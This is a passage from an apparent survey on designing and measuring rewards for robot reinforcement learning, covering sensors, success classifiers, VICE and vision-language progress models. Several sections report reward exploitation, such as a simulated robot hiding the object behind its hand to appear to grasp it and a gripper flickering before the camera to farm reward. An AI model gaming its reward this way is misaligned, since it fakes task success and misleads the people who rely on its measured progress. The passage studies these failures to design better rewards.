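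*Aero Hand Open* (2026) used a similar reward to train a hand to spin a cube. The physical hand could spin the cube too, but the team did not record the cube's pose, so it could only estimate the cube's speed from a video. Each turn took about 55 seconds, compared with about 12 in simulation. The robot could not have calculated its training reward from the seven motor encoders that guided it.

Even a simulator's velocity reading can be too noisy to make a good reward. In *Rotating without Seeing* (2023), rewarding this noisy reading often made the object vibrate around one pose. Rewarding the change in angle between steps produced consistent rotation, because vibration then adds up to no net reward, as does a walking robot's rocking back and forth. The designer can also describe spinning as a series of target orientations. *AnyRotate* (2024) formulates the task both ways, which supports TC's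 point that the designer chooses the kind of goal.

Lifting is another kind of exception, because a gripper can partly sense it through its own joints. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, the robot registered a firm grasp when the gripper received a command to close but could not close fully, and a successful lift when the gripper was also more than 7 cm above the robot's base. Both checks use only proprioception. They do not identify the object and could miss a thin card. Rewarding the gripper for approaching the right object required colour detection and a depth camera.

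Walking also becomes hard to specify when the designer cares how it looks. Margolis and colleagues call body speed alone "an underspecified objective", because many gaits reach the same speed. Their robot tended to sink and lean forward when it ran fast, so they added penalties for its height and tilt. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a policy trained on the speed reward alone followed its commands but did very badly on the usual penalties. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) likewise found that hands trained purely by reinforcement learning moved unnaturally, and that a person's intuition about good movement was hard to express as a formula.

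For some locomotion tasks, a speed command is not a useful starting point for the reward. *APEX* (2026) trains humanoids to climb onto high platforms, where no single speed or pattern of contacts suits the whole climb. Its task reward depends on whether the robot has just beaten its best progress so far in that attempt. This reward has more in common with the rewards for the staged tasks than with the reward for walking at a steady speed.

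The division between easy and hard rewards therefore only roughly matches the division between locomotion and manipulation. A reward is easier to measure when the goal concerns the robot's own body, and easier to write when steady motion counts as success at every moment. Ordinary walking meets both conditions. A reward for spinning an object is easy to write but hard to measure, and a reward for folding a shirt is hard to write and to measure.

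## Measuring manipulation success with added sensors and trained classifiers

A robot's joint sensors can detect that its gripper has closed on something, but not whether a cap is on straight or a cloth lies flat. Many researchers who train manipulation on physical robots have therefore added sensors to the scene or trained a classifier to recognise success in camera images.

Ibarz and colleagues worked around the problem in most of their experiments. Some used extra sensors, such as a motion sensor on a door, and others used a simple test, such as comparing two photographs. A third method needs no reward during training. The robot practises unattended and learns to predict what its camera will show after a given series of movements. A person then supplies a picture of the desired result, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted outcome matches it. Robots have folded shorts and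 put an apple on a plate this way. But the match between the predicted and desired pictures is still a reward estimate, and the search can exploit errors in it. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that none of these methods will necessarily work for every task.

### Rigs that measure the result

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), a robot held a shape-sorting cube in its left gripper, so its joint angles gave the cube's position. The robot also learned to hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. The reward rose as three points on the working gripper approached their target positions, and fell when the robot used large torques. The policy had to find the target in the camera images, without being given its position.

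Each task took 156 to 288 five-second trials and three to four hours of training, most of it computation. The robot succeeded in 89% of trials with the bottle cap and 100% with the coat hanger from the positions used in training, and in 83% and 100% from new positions.

The same experiments show why the researchers did not rely on the camera to measure the target's position. A network they trained to do this had an average error of about 1.3 cm, while many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. A policy that used these estimates never got the block into the cube. That test concerned the policy's input, but a reward based on the same estimates would have contained the same error. Holding the target avoided the problem, but this works only for objects that a robot can hold still. For objects that move freely, the paper suggests motion capture.

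*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) put the sensor on the object instead. Two robot arms learned to pull open a door with an inertial measurement unit, the kind of motion sensor that legged robots carry, attached to its back. The reward had the form

r = −c₁ × (distance from hand to handle) + c₂ × (progress of the door towards open) − c₃ × (size of the commands),

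where the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weight of each term. The robots calculated the first term from their own joint angles and the known position of the handle. The second term came from the door sensor.

The two arms learned the task in about 2.5 hours by pooling their experience, and then opened the door in all 20 trials. A single arm needed well over four hours. For part of the training, the arms placed their hooks near the handle without pulling, much as the simulated arm in the brick-stacking task hovered beside the brick. According to the paper, a reward for success alone would have made the task considerably harder.

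The policy also received the door sensor's reading as an input, so the robot still needed a sensor on the door after training. The arms could not move the door between attempts, so they practised with it in one position.

### Simple tests for success

Measuring whether a grasp succeeded requires no sensor on the object if the robot is allowed to pick up any object. In *QT-Opt* (2018), seven robot arms practised picking things out of bins. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the way and a camera photographed the bin. The arm then opened its gripper over the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the arm had been holding something, the object was now in the bin and the pictures differed. The robot received a reward of 1 if the difference exceeded a threshold, minus 0.05 for each step it had taken. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the system also used the gripper's position sensor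 to judge whether it had caught something.

This test also put the object back for the next attempt, so the robots could practise at night and at weekends without supervision. Over four months they made 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours. A policy trained on this data picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts, and a further 28,000 grasps with the improving policy raised this to 96%.

The researchers then examined the best policy's 28 recorded failures. In three of them the robot had grasped an object, probably one too small to change the image much. These were false negatives, which Lin and colleagues had found less harmful than false positives in their simulated reaching task. Checking only the recorded failures can't reveal false positives, so the test's overall error rate remains unknown. The test also can't identify the object, so it would not work for a robot that has to fetch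 a particular mug.

In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) used an even simpler test for lifting a block. The robot earned a reward only when its touch sensor registered contact and its gripper was at least 15 cm above the table. An untrained arm almost never meets both conditions, so they also gave it six practice goals based on raw sensor readings. Two were to switch the touch sensor on or off, and four were to shift the block's colour left, right, up or down in the camera images. To track the colour, the program only had to find pixels of roughly the right colour and average their positions in the image, so it did not need to locate the block in space.

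After about 9,000 attempts over six days, the physical arm lifted the block reliably. In simulation, an arm trained without the practice goals never learned to lift it. The simulated arm learned faster with a hand-designed reward for reaching and grasping, but that reward required the block's exact position.

Hertweck and colleagues' arm also learned ball-in-a-cup, in about 4,000 attempts over three days, without the kind of demonstration that had helped Kober and Peters' robot. The practice goals again came from ordinary cameras. Touch and height had been enough to define lifting, but the reward for a catch required a motion-capture system.

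The least informative reward in these experiments is −1 for every step until the robot reaches its goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang et al., 2024) used this reward to train two robot arms and two small wheeled robots to approach a target. A program ended the attempt when the target filled a set share of the camera image, which was 12% for one arm whose target was a bean bag. An object's share of the image grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance, so a bean bag that covers 3% of the image from 40 cm away covers about 12% from 20 cm.

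All four robots learned from images, with between 1.1 and 4.4 hours of movement. The method depends on the untrained robot sometimes reaching the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues adjusted the time limit on each attempt, aiming for at least ten such hits in 20,000 steps. The arm that looked for the bean bag averaged 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. Longer attempts give a robot more time to find the target, but also more time to stay stuck in an unhelpful position.

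Simulated arms learned faster when rewarded for getting closer to the target, but once trained, arms given the reward of −1 per step reached it two to three times as quickly. On the physical arms this advantage was small. A false detection would be especially harmful with the −1 reward because it would end the penalties. A robot that could finish an attempt after 20 steps by pointing its camera at a red jumper would score −20, while one that took 60 steps to reach the real red target would score −60.

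| Task | Source of the reward | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fitting and hanging tasks | Target held in the robot's other gripper | 3–4 hours each | 89–100% success |
| Pulling a door open | Motion sensor on the door | 2.5 hours with two arms | 20 out of 20 |
| Grasping any object | Photographs before and after release | About 800 robot hours, plus 28,000 grasps | 96% on new objects |
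| Lifting a block | Touch sensor and gripper height | 6 days | Reliable lifting |
| Ball-in-a-cup | Motion capture | 3 days | Learned to catch |
| Approaching a target | Share of the camera image | 1.1–4.4 hours of movement | Learned on four robots |

These robots learned to handle objects, or at least reach them, once their designers found an easy way to detect success. The table is a biased sample, since researchers tend to choose tasks they can measure and publish the ones that work. But it shows that physical robots could learn manipulation from a measured reward years before learned walking reached commercial products in large numbers.

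Almost every task needed a new arrangement for measuring success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) lists further examples, including thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to detect whether a door is open. It describes this extra equipment as a major obstacle to wider use. Each new door needs its own sensor, whereas a legged robot carries its speed sensors with it to a new building.

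### Training a classifier to recognise success

A success classifier needs only a camera and some labelled pictures. People collect images of the finished task, usually along with images of failures, and train a neural network to tell them apart. For each new image s, the network outputs a probability p(success | s). Singh and colleagues use its logarithm as the reward:

r(s) = log p(success | s).

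An image with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of −4.6, one with 0.1 gets −2.3, and one with 1 gets 0. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the robot can receive useful feedback well before it finishes the task.

This helps only if the probability rises gradually, but neural networks often switch abruptly from one answer to the other. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output by training on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image, for example, has the label 0.7.

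A classifier can also accept several outcomes as success. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The pictures of success showed books in different slots, and the robot learned to use the nearest one. With a single goal picture, it would have aimed for the same slot every time.

In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined such classifiers with an efficient learning algorithm and a controller for delicate contact, and released the result as free software. Their robot learned to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move an object between bins. Training took 25 to 50 minutes per policy on average, and success rates were perfect or nearly perfect. The algorithm drew half of each batch of data from earlier examples such as demonstrations, so the robot didn't have to discover success by chance.

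The reward for the circuit-board task came from the gripper's position, on the assumption that the board did not slip, so the task did not need a classifier. Moving the object between bins required two policies, one for each direction, and each needed its own reward. Luo and colleagues attribute the short training times mainly to careful engineering, as Smith and colleagues did for walking.

A follow-up system, HIL-SERL, lets a person correct the robot while it learns. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the team trained its classifiers. A person steered the robot through the task with a 3D mouse and pressed a button when it succeeded. The program labelled the images from those moments 1 and all others 0. The team then added a small network to an existing image-recognition network and trained it for only 100 iterations.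 For some tasks, the team also collected images that the classifier might get wrong, including failures that looked like successes.

The same approach now appears in standard software instructions. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* explains how to train a classifier for a common robot arm. The operator presses one key for success and another for failure, and the guide recommends three failure images for every success. It advises moving the arm slowly towards the goal to collect varied failures, then making small movements at the goal to collect varied successes. During training, the program sets any probability below 0.8 to zero.

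For tasks with a fixed target position, RLinf can also label the images automatically. It counts an image as a success if the gripper has reached the target. But if a plug has slipped in the gripper, the gripper can reach the target while the plug is outside the socket, and the classifier is then trained on a wrong label.

In RLinf's setup for physical robots, the classifier also determines when an attempt has succeeded and triggers the reset. A false positive therefore adds a wrong reward, ends the attempt before the robot can finish the task, and is recorded as a success in the training log.

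### Why rare successes make false rewards common

Even an accurate classifier can give mostly false rewards if the robot rarely succeeds. Take a robot that makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 1% of them. Its classifier detects 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures:

- of the 10 successes, it rewards 9.5 on average;
- of the 990 failures, it rewards 19.8 on average.

The robot receives about 29 rewards, of which about 20, or two thirds, are false. If the robot succeeded in half of its attempts, the same classifier would give 475 true rewards and 10 false ones, so about 2% would be false.

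To bring the false share down to 10% when only 1% of attempts succeed, the classifier could accept no more than about 0.1% of failures. Few teams could verify such a rate, because it would take thousands of labelled failures. The problem gets worse if the classifier checks every image instead of only the last one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image and independent errors, an attempt with 100 images has almost a 10% chance of producing at least one false reward. In practice, neighbouring images look alike and tend to produce the same error, so the true figure would be lower.

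If the errors are random, learning may still succeed. On Rad and colleagues' measure J, this classifier scores 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so a successful attempt still earns far more on average than a failed one. Errors that the robot can repeat are the danger. Suppose the gripper happens to cover the peg's hole in 40 of the robot's 1,000 attempts, and all 20 or so false rewards come from those 40. Covering the hole then earns a reward about half the time, while everything else earns one about 1% of the time, so the robot will learn to cover the hole. If it does so in all of the next 1,000 attempts, it will collect about 500 rewards without inserting the peg once. The classifier won't have changed, but its false-positive rate will have risen from 2% to 50%.

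Starting with a policy that already succeeds sometimes reduces the share of rewards that are false. The *QT-Opt* robots began with a simple programmed routine that grasped something in 15% to 30% of attempts. At a 20% success rate, the classifier in the example above would give 190 true rewards and 16 false ones, so 8% would be false. Demonstrations and human corrections have a similar effect, which is another reason they suit classifier rewards. But they don't remove repeatable classifier errors, which a robot can still find later.

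### Reward exploitation in practice

The best-known example of a robot exploiting a visual reward comes from a simulation. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a method for training programs using people's judgements of short video clips. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the object.

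Hertweck and colleagues saw a similar result with one of their practice goals. To reward a change in a sensor reading z, they used

r = α(z_t − z_{t−1})/(z_max − z_min),

where α is 1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If z is the average horizontal position of the block's colour, moving the block to the right earns a reward and moving it back loses the same amount. When they removed the penalty for moving back, the simulated gripper learned to pass back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. The colour's average position kept changing, and the robot earned a reward each time it changed in the right direction.

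Restoring the penalty fixed this, for the same reason that a walking robot earns nothing by rocking back and forth. But the robot could still exploit the reward when much of the background was the same colour as the block. It shifted the average by covering some of the background with its arm, and it failed to learn to handle the block.

Singh and colleagues tested a task in which a physical robot arm held a cloth above a box and had to drape it smoothly over the top. For comparison, they trained one policy with a reward based only on the distance from the gripper to its correct final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line and earned a high reward, but the cloth did not end up over the box, because draping it requires a curved path. Although the position sensor worked correctly, the reward contained no information about the cloth.

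Singh and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers, trained once and then left unchanged, on this task and two others. Policies trained with these classifiers failed all ten trials on each task. They explain that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the classifier's training images, which the classifier may wrongly label as successes. Preventing this completely would require failure images that cover everything the robot could do.

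A classifier can also make errors when the scene changes, even if the robot isn't exploiting it. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in one of their laboratories switched off for part of the night, so the robots collected very dark images. *EvoHIL* (2026) reports that such changes still corrupt the rewards of physical robots, because teams usually train the classifier before the robot starts learning and then leave it fixed. People supervising the robot often notice its mistakes, but their corrections do not update the classifier.

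### Updating the classifier during training

If a robot keeps finding new ways to get a false reward, the obvious remedy is to add those failures to the classifier's training data. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, automated this with a method called VICE. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The program trains the classifier to distinguish these states from the examples of success, treating everything the robot did as a failure.
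3. The robot improves its policy with the updated classifier as its reward.

Labelling every attempt as a failure seems wrong, since some attempts succeed. The method works because the real successes also appear among the success examples. Leaving out the robot's actions for simplicity, and assuming equal numbers of both kinds of image, the best possible classifier outputs

D(s) = p_example(s)/(p_example(s) + p_policy(s)),

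where p_example(s) is how often image s appears among the success examples and p_policy(s) is how often it appears in the robot's own attempts. An image of the gripper covering the hole never appears among the examples, so once the robot has tried this trick a few times, D falls towards 0. An image of an inserted peg may be equally common in both sets, in which case D is 0.5. Real success therefore keeps earning more than the trick.

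The formula also shows two weaknesses. If the robot succeeds in a way that none of the examples show, D is 0, so VICE discourages the unfamiliar success as it would a failure. And because D approaches 0.5 when the robot does everything right, the classifier's output no longer measures the chance of success.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks, with between 500 and 10,000 success examples for each. In one, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. On average, it ended up 2.7 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, 0.6 metres with VICE, and 1.6 metres with the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere. VICE's learned reward did better than the true one because it rose as the ant got closer, whereas the true reward stayed at 0 until the ant arrived. In a small maze, the true reward worked better. These results suggest that a simulator's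 exact reward is not always an advantage.

Collecting thousands of success images and millions of practice steps is impractical on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues therefore adapted VICE to reuse old experience and added labels from a person during training. At regular intervals, the program showed a person the image that the classifier had scored highest since the last query, and the person labeled it as a success or failure. In their tests, the common strategy of choosing the images that the classifier was least sure of worked less well. Only a high-scoring image can be a harmful false positive, so labeling one is more likely to reveal an error that the robot is exploiting.

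The researchers supplied 80 success images for each of three tasks. During training, the robot requested 25 labels for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth and 75 for shelving a book. The mug task required a label for only about one time step in 250. Training took about 1.5, 4 and 3 hours respectively. The table shows success rates over ten trials on the physical robot.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Questions only | VICE and questions |
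|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

VICE provides many failure examples without human effort, while the questions add new examples of success. Only the combination worked on all three tasks. Each result in the table comes from only ten trials, so the table is stronger evidence for the large gap between a fixed classifier and the combined method than for the figure of 100%.

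*EvoHIL* also updates the classifier as the robot learns, using successes confirmed by a supervisor. It treats other images as provisional failures and gives them less weight. It never uses the classifier's positive predictions as examples of success, because a false positive would then become training data and make the same error more likely. It blends in each update gradually so that the reward doesn't change abruptly. *EvoHIL* tested this on six manipulation tasks with two types of physical robot.

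All of these remedies rely on a person who can recognise success. If that person sees only the robot's camera image, a gripper that hides the object can mislead both the person and the classifier.

Ibarz and colleagues warn that a robot can exploit its reward model even when the model keeps learning alongside it. In 2020, they considered learning rewards with little human supervision an unsolved problem. Researchers also usually have to collect new images and train a new classifier for each task, which is one reason they are interested in using general-purpose vision-language models to judge success.

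## Vision-language models that estimate task progress

One reward formula covers many walking tasks. Manipulation would have a similarly general reward if a single model could take a video of any robot and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and return a number for how well the robot is doing. For a new task, the designer would write a new instruction instead of installing a sensor or training a classifier. Vision-language models, which take images or video with text and output text, are the obvious candidates because they can already recognise objects such as mugs and sinks.

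*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use such general models to judge robots. Some return a probability of success, while others return a percentage of completion, a preference between two attempts or the number of seconds left. Each of these is a reward estimate, and a robot can learn to exploit its errors, just as it can with a single-task classifier.

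### Progress, and why one image may not show it

Progress is how far an attempt has advanced towards completing the instruction, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A progress model has to score every moment of the attempt, including moments when the robot undoes its own work, whereas a success classifier only has to recognise the end of the task. The score also depends on the instruction. A mug held above a sink is close to the end of "put the mug in the sink" but near the start of "wash the mug and hang it up".

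*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes progress as a hidden state that depends on history, not as a property of an image. When a robot has to move several objects, for example, the first and second pick can look nearly identical. Or suppose a robot has to put two scoops of coffee into a machine and close the lid after each. With the lid closed, the machine looks the same after one scoop as after two, though the true progress is 0.5 and 1. A model that receives only the current image must give both the same score, so even the best compromise, 0.75, is wrong by 0.25 each time.

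A longer video contains the missing information, but a model may not use it. *ProgressCompass* (2026) found that existing models' progress estimates stayed far from the true value even when the models received the whole history. Giving the models the right context reduced their errors by 77% to 82%.

### How researchers build progress models

The simplest approach uses an existing model without further training. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, e_image and e_text. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

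r = (e_text · e_image) / (‖e_text‖ ‖e_image‖).

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this reward on simulated manipulation tasks. The numbers for different images grouped by camera angle more than by task, and the reward rose and fell erratically during a correct attempt. Irrelevant actions also tended to earn small positive scores, which a robot could keep collecting without finishing the task.

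Later methods estimate progress by prompting a vision-language model. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL shuffles the frames of a video before prompting the model to estimate how complete the task is in each, so the model can't simply give later frames higher numbers. *D&A* (2026) reports that with simple prompts, even leading models do little more than detect success, and that existing methods often find progress in failed attempts. Its method prompts the model to describe what happens in the scene, then grade that description against explicit criteria. With no extra training, this matched or beat models trained specifically as reward models.

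A second approach trains a model on the time order of successful demonstrations. Frame t of a demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T, so a frame halfway through is labeled 50% progress. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they equate progress with elapsed time. If a person spends half of a demonstration lining up a plug, the labels rise by 0.5 while the plug hardly moves. The model also can't learn from successful demonstrations how the score should change when the robot drops an object.

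ReWiND adds this missing experience by playing demonstrations backwards, with progress labels that decrease as the video rewinds. According to a blog post by Zhang and Anwar, the method needs five demonstrations per task and part of a large public collection of robot videos. The robot then practised a new task with only the instruction and the learned reward, and its policy improved fivefold in an hour. However, rewinding a video of a hand placing a cup shows the hand carefully taking it away, not the cup falling and rolling as it would in a real accident.

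A model can also compare two moments instead of grading one. *Robo-Dopamine*'s model sees the start and the goal as well as a "before" and an "after" image, and returns a number H between −1 and 1. A positive H is the share of the remaining distance that the robot has covered, and a negative H is the share of its progress that it has lost:

p_new = p + H(1 − p) if H ≥ 0, and p_new = p + Hp if H < 0.

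From a progress of 0.6, an H of 0.5 leads to 0.8 and an H of −0.5 leads to 0.3. The total always stays between 0 and 1, but small errors accumulate. If the model returns 0.01 each time for a robot that is standing still, 40 comparisons raise its apparent progress from 0 to 0.33.

Comparing whole attempts makes it easier to learn from failures. It is hard to assign a progress percentage to each frame of a failed attempt, but most people can rank the attempt below a success. Robometer combines time labels with such comparisons. According to *Yuheng* (2026), Robometer's training data includes over a million attempts.

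The most expensive approach trains on explicit labels of progress or failure. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) used labelled robot failures and reported an average progress error of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best version detected task completion with a balanced accuracy of 98%. *SARM2* (2026) divides long tasks into stages. When a robot folded shorts, SARM2's score rose during real progress, levelled off or dipped while the robot struggled, and dropped sharply after a serious failure. A version of Robometer fine-tuned on the same labelled attempts often gave rising scores while the robot was visibly struggling.

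### From a progress score to a reward

A progress score still has to be converted into a reward. The obvious method, using the score itself as the reward at every step, favours delaying completion. A robot that holds an object just short of its goal for 100 steps at a score of 0.9 receives a total reward of 90. One that finishes in 50 steps, with its score rising steadily from 0 to 1, receives only about 25 if success ends the attempt. Using the change in score as the reward instead favours finishing, because the first robot then receives 0.9 in total and the second receives 1.

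Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, makes this idea exact when the return is discounted. It keeps the original reward for the task and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it, γ the discount factor and Φ any function of the state, such as a progress score. Over T steps, nearly everything cancels:

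F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If a run never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the same policies are best with or without it, however bad the progress score is. If attempts end, the designer has to set Φ to zero at the end of each one to keep this guarantee.

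The guarantee applies only when the change in the score is added to an existing reward. If that change is the robot's only reward and Φ isn't reset to zero when the episode ends, the robot maximises γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted final score, and any error in that score becomes part of its goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover the speed of learning. A misleading Φ can misdirect exploration for so long that the robot doesn't find the best policy before training ends.

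Some systems avoid lingering in other ways. RoboReward gives its score once, at the end of the attempt. Robometer's own recipe, as *CriticHack* describes it, gives the progress score minus a penalty at each step, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. If the penalty is at least as large as the highest score, lingering can't increase the total reward. But the robot then has another reason to trigger a false success, because ending the attempt stops the penalties.

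### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested which kind of label a reward model should learn. They trained vision-language models on videos of complete attempts at three simulated tasks. One version predicted success or failure, one a continuous progress score, and one a grade from 1 to 5. They then used each version's predictions as the reward for improving a policy that had started from demonstrations.

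Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's exact reward, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. The exact reward was also binary, so the binary format itself did not cause the poor result. The cause may be that misjudging a near miss changes a binary reward by its full range, while an error of one grade on the five-point scale changes the reward by a quarter of its range.

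They also measured the accuracy of reward models saved at different stages of training and used each to train policies. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. This is useful because checking a reward model against stored videos takes far fewer resources than training a robot with it. But the models all came from one family and the tasks were simulated, so the result does not show that accuracy would predict performance equally well across different designs.

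To train a general model on real robots, Lee and colleagues needed failures, and public collections of robot data contain mostly successes. They made failures from successful videos in two ways:

- They changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf.
- They cut the video short, so that the robot appears to have stopped partway.

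Another vision-language model rejected labels that didn't fit. Lee and colleagues also added trials from RoboArena, a project in which people scored the successes and natural failures of real robot policies. The training set had 45,072 examples. The test set had 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every label. None of the test set's task descriptions appeared in training. Grade 1 meant no relevant change, grade 4 meant one minor requirement was missing, and grade 5 meant the robot had met every requirement.

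They compared 22 models, including two of their own. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.665 of a grade. The error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5, and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about robots. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. Accuracy also varied a great deal between data sources. On videos of one two-armed robot, the larger model was off by 1.394 grades.

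Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen. Each policy practised for 6,000 steps, in attempts of at most 70 steps, and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. For comparison, a person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
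|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With RoboReward, the robot went from 1 success to 10 on the first task and from 2 to 16 on the second, gains that are hard to attribute to chance. With the human reward, it reached 15 and 18 successes. The human reward did better on both tasks, but with so few trials, chance could explain the differences between the two rewards. The arm had no sensor on the toy or the drawer, and nobody had trained a classifier for either task.

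### Refining a policy and training one from scratch

RoboReward grades a finished attempt. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate versions of one vision-language model to give rewards during the attempt. The first compares two frames and returns 1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it isn't. The second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third returns 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The training videos came from 24 sources, including videos of people handling objects, and all the progress labels came from the order of the frames in time.

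Wu and colleagues started with a policy that had learned simulated tasks from demonstrations and succeeded in 55.6% of trials. After about 768,000 steps of practice, the success rate was 58.9% with the progress reward, 57.0% with the completion reward and 56.6% with the comparison reward. Adding all three together gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. The simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, so the test left little room for differences between rewards. The order of the rewards is uncertain because they trained only one policy per reward, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by about two percentage points.

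In the same test, the robot reached 57.4% with Robometer, 53.4% with RoboReward and 51.1% with TOPReward. With the last two, it performed worse than before training. RoboReward had been trained to grade complete attempts, but here it had to give a reward every few steps.

Speed is another constraint. A progress score took about 0.36 seconds to compute and a comparison about 7 seconds, because the comparison model wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues requested a new score every ten steps and used the previous score as the reward in between.

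On physical robots, the team collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, then retrained the policy by imitation, giving attempts with high scores more weight and discarding those with poor scores. Success rose from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 43% to 55% for stacking a can on a cube, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue from a box. With scores from the untuned model, success reached 95% on the tissue task but fell to 18% on the drawer task.

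*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which simulated robots learned 75 tasks without demonstrations. It also gives the vision-language model a smaller role. First, a large model splits the task into steps, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, and writes a dense reward for each using exact positions from the simulator. During practice, a second model looks at an image from the start of the attempt and a current one and judges only whether the current step is complete. If it is, the robot gets a single bonus, and the next step's reward replaces the current one.

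| Reward | Average success over 75 tasks |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| *RoboStep*, exact rules check each step | 58.8% |
| *RoboStep*, vision-language model checks each step | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1, a progress model | 11.8% |
| Success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

Four of the five general reward models did worse than a reward for success alone. Zhang, Yi and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are better at checking steps than at estimating overall progress. But the comparison is uneven, because their method's dense rewards use exact positions while the progress models see only images. A control without the dense rewards, which rewarded only completed steps, reached just 11.8%. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from the exact positions, which a physical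 robot would have to measure.

The model's checks did better than exact rules on tasks where a rule is hard to write. The success rate with the model versus rules was 51.9% versus 39.5% on tasks with fluids, and 31.5% versus 27.0% on tasks with deformable objects such as cloth.

False acceptances reduced success more than false rejections did. When Zhang, Yi and colleagues deliberately made the check accept 30% of incomplete steps, success on a set of tasks fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When it rejected 30% of completed steps instead, success was still 66.0%. The robot can try again after a false rejection, but a false acceptance moves it on to the next step too early. Lin and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in their reaching task. Checking more often creates more chances for a false acceptance. On one group of tasks, success was 12.7% with a check every 16 steps, compared with 31.4%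 with a check every 128.

Robometer helped slightly in Wu and colleagues' test and hardly at all in this one. The starting policy may explain much of the difference. Progress models learn mostly from competent demonstrations, while an untrained robot flails in ways those videos rarely show. Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Their progress model, which stayed fixed, agreed with the simulator on 80% of pairwise comparisons in attempts by the starting policy and on 93% after that policy had improved.

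### The best models in late 2026

Two large benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested the newest models. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 2,792 recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 20 of them on real robots. Among models that received no example of the task, Flora had the highest overall score, 53.0. It has 27 billion parameters, and its training covered partial outcomes and the quality of individual steps. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 41.9, though neither is a specialised reward model. RoboReward scored below 2, partly because the benchmark gave its five-grade output zero for consistency. Another test counted every tie between a success and a failure as a mistake, which also penalises a model with only five possible answers.

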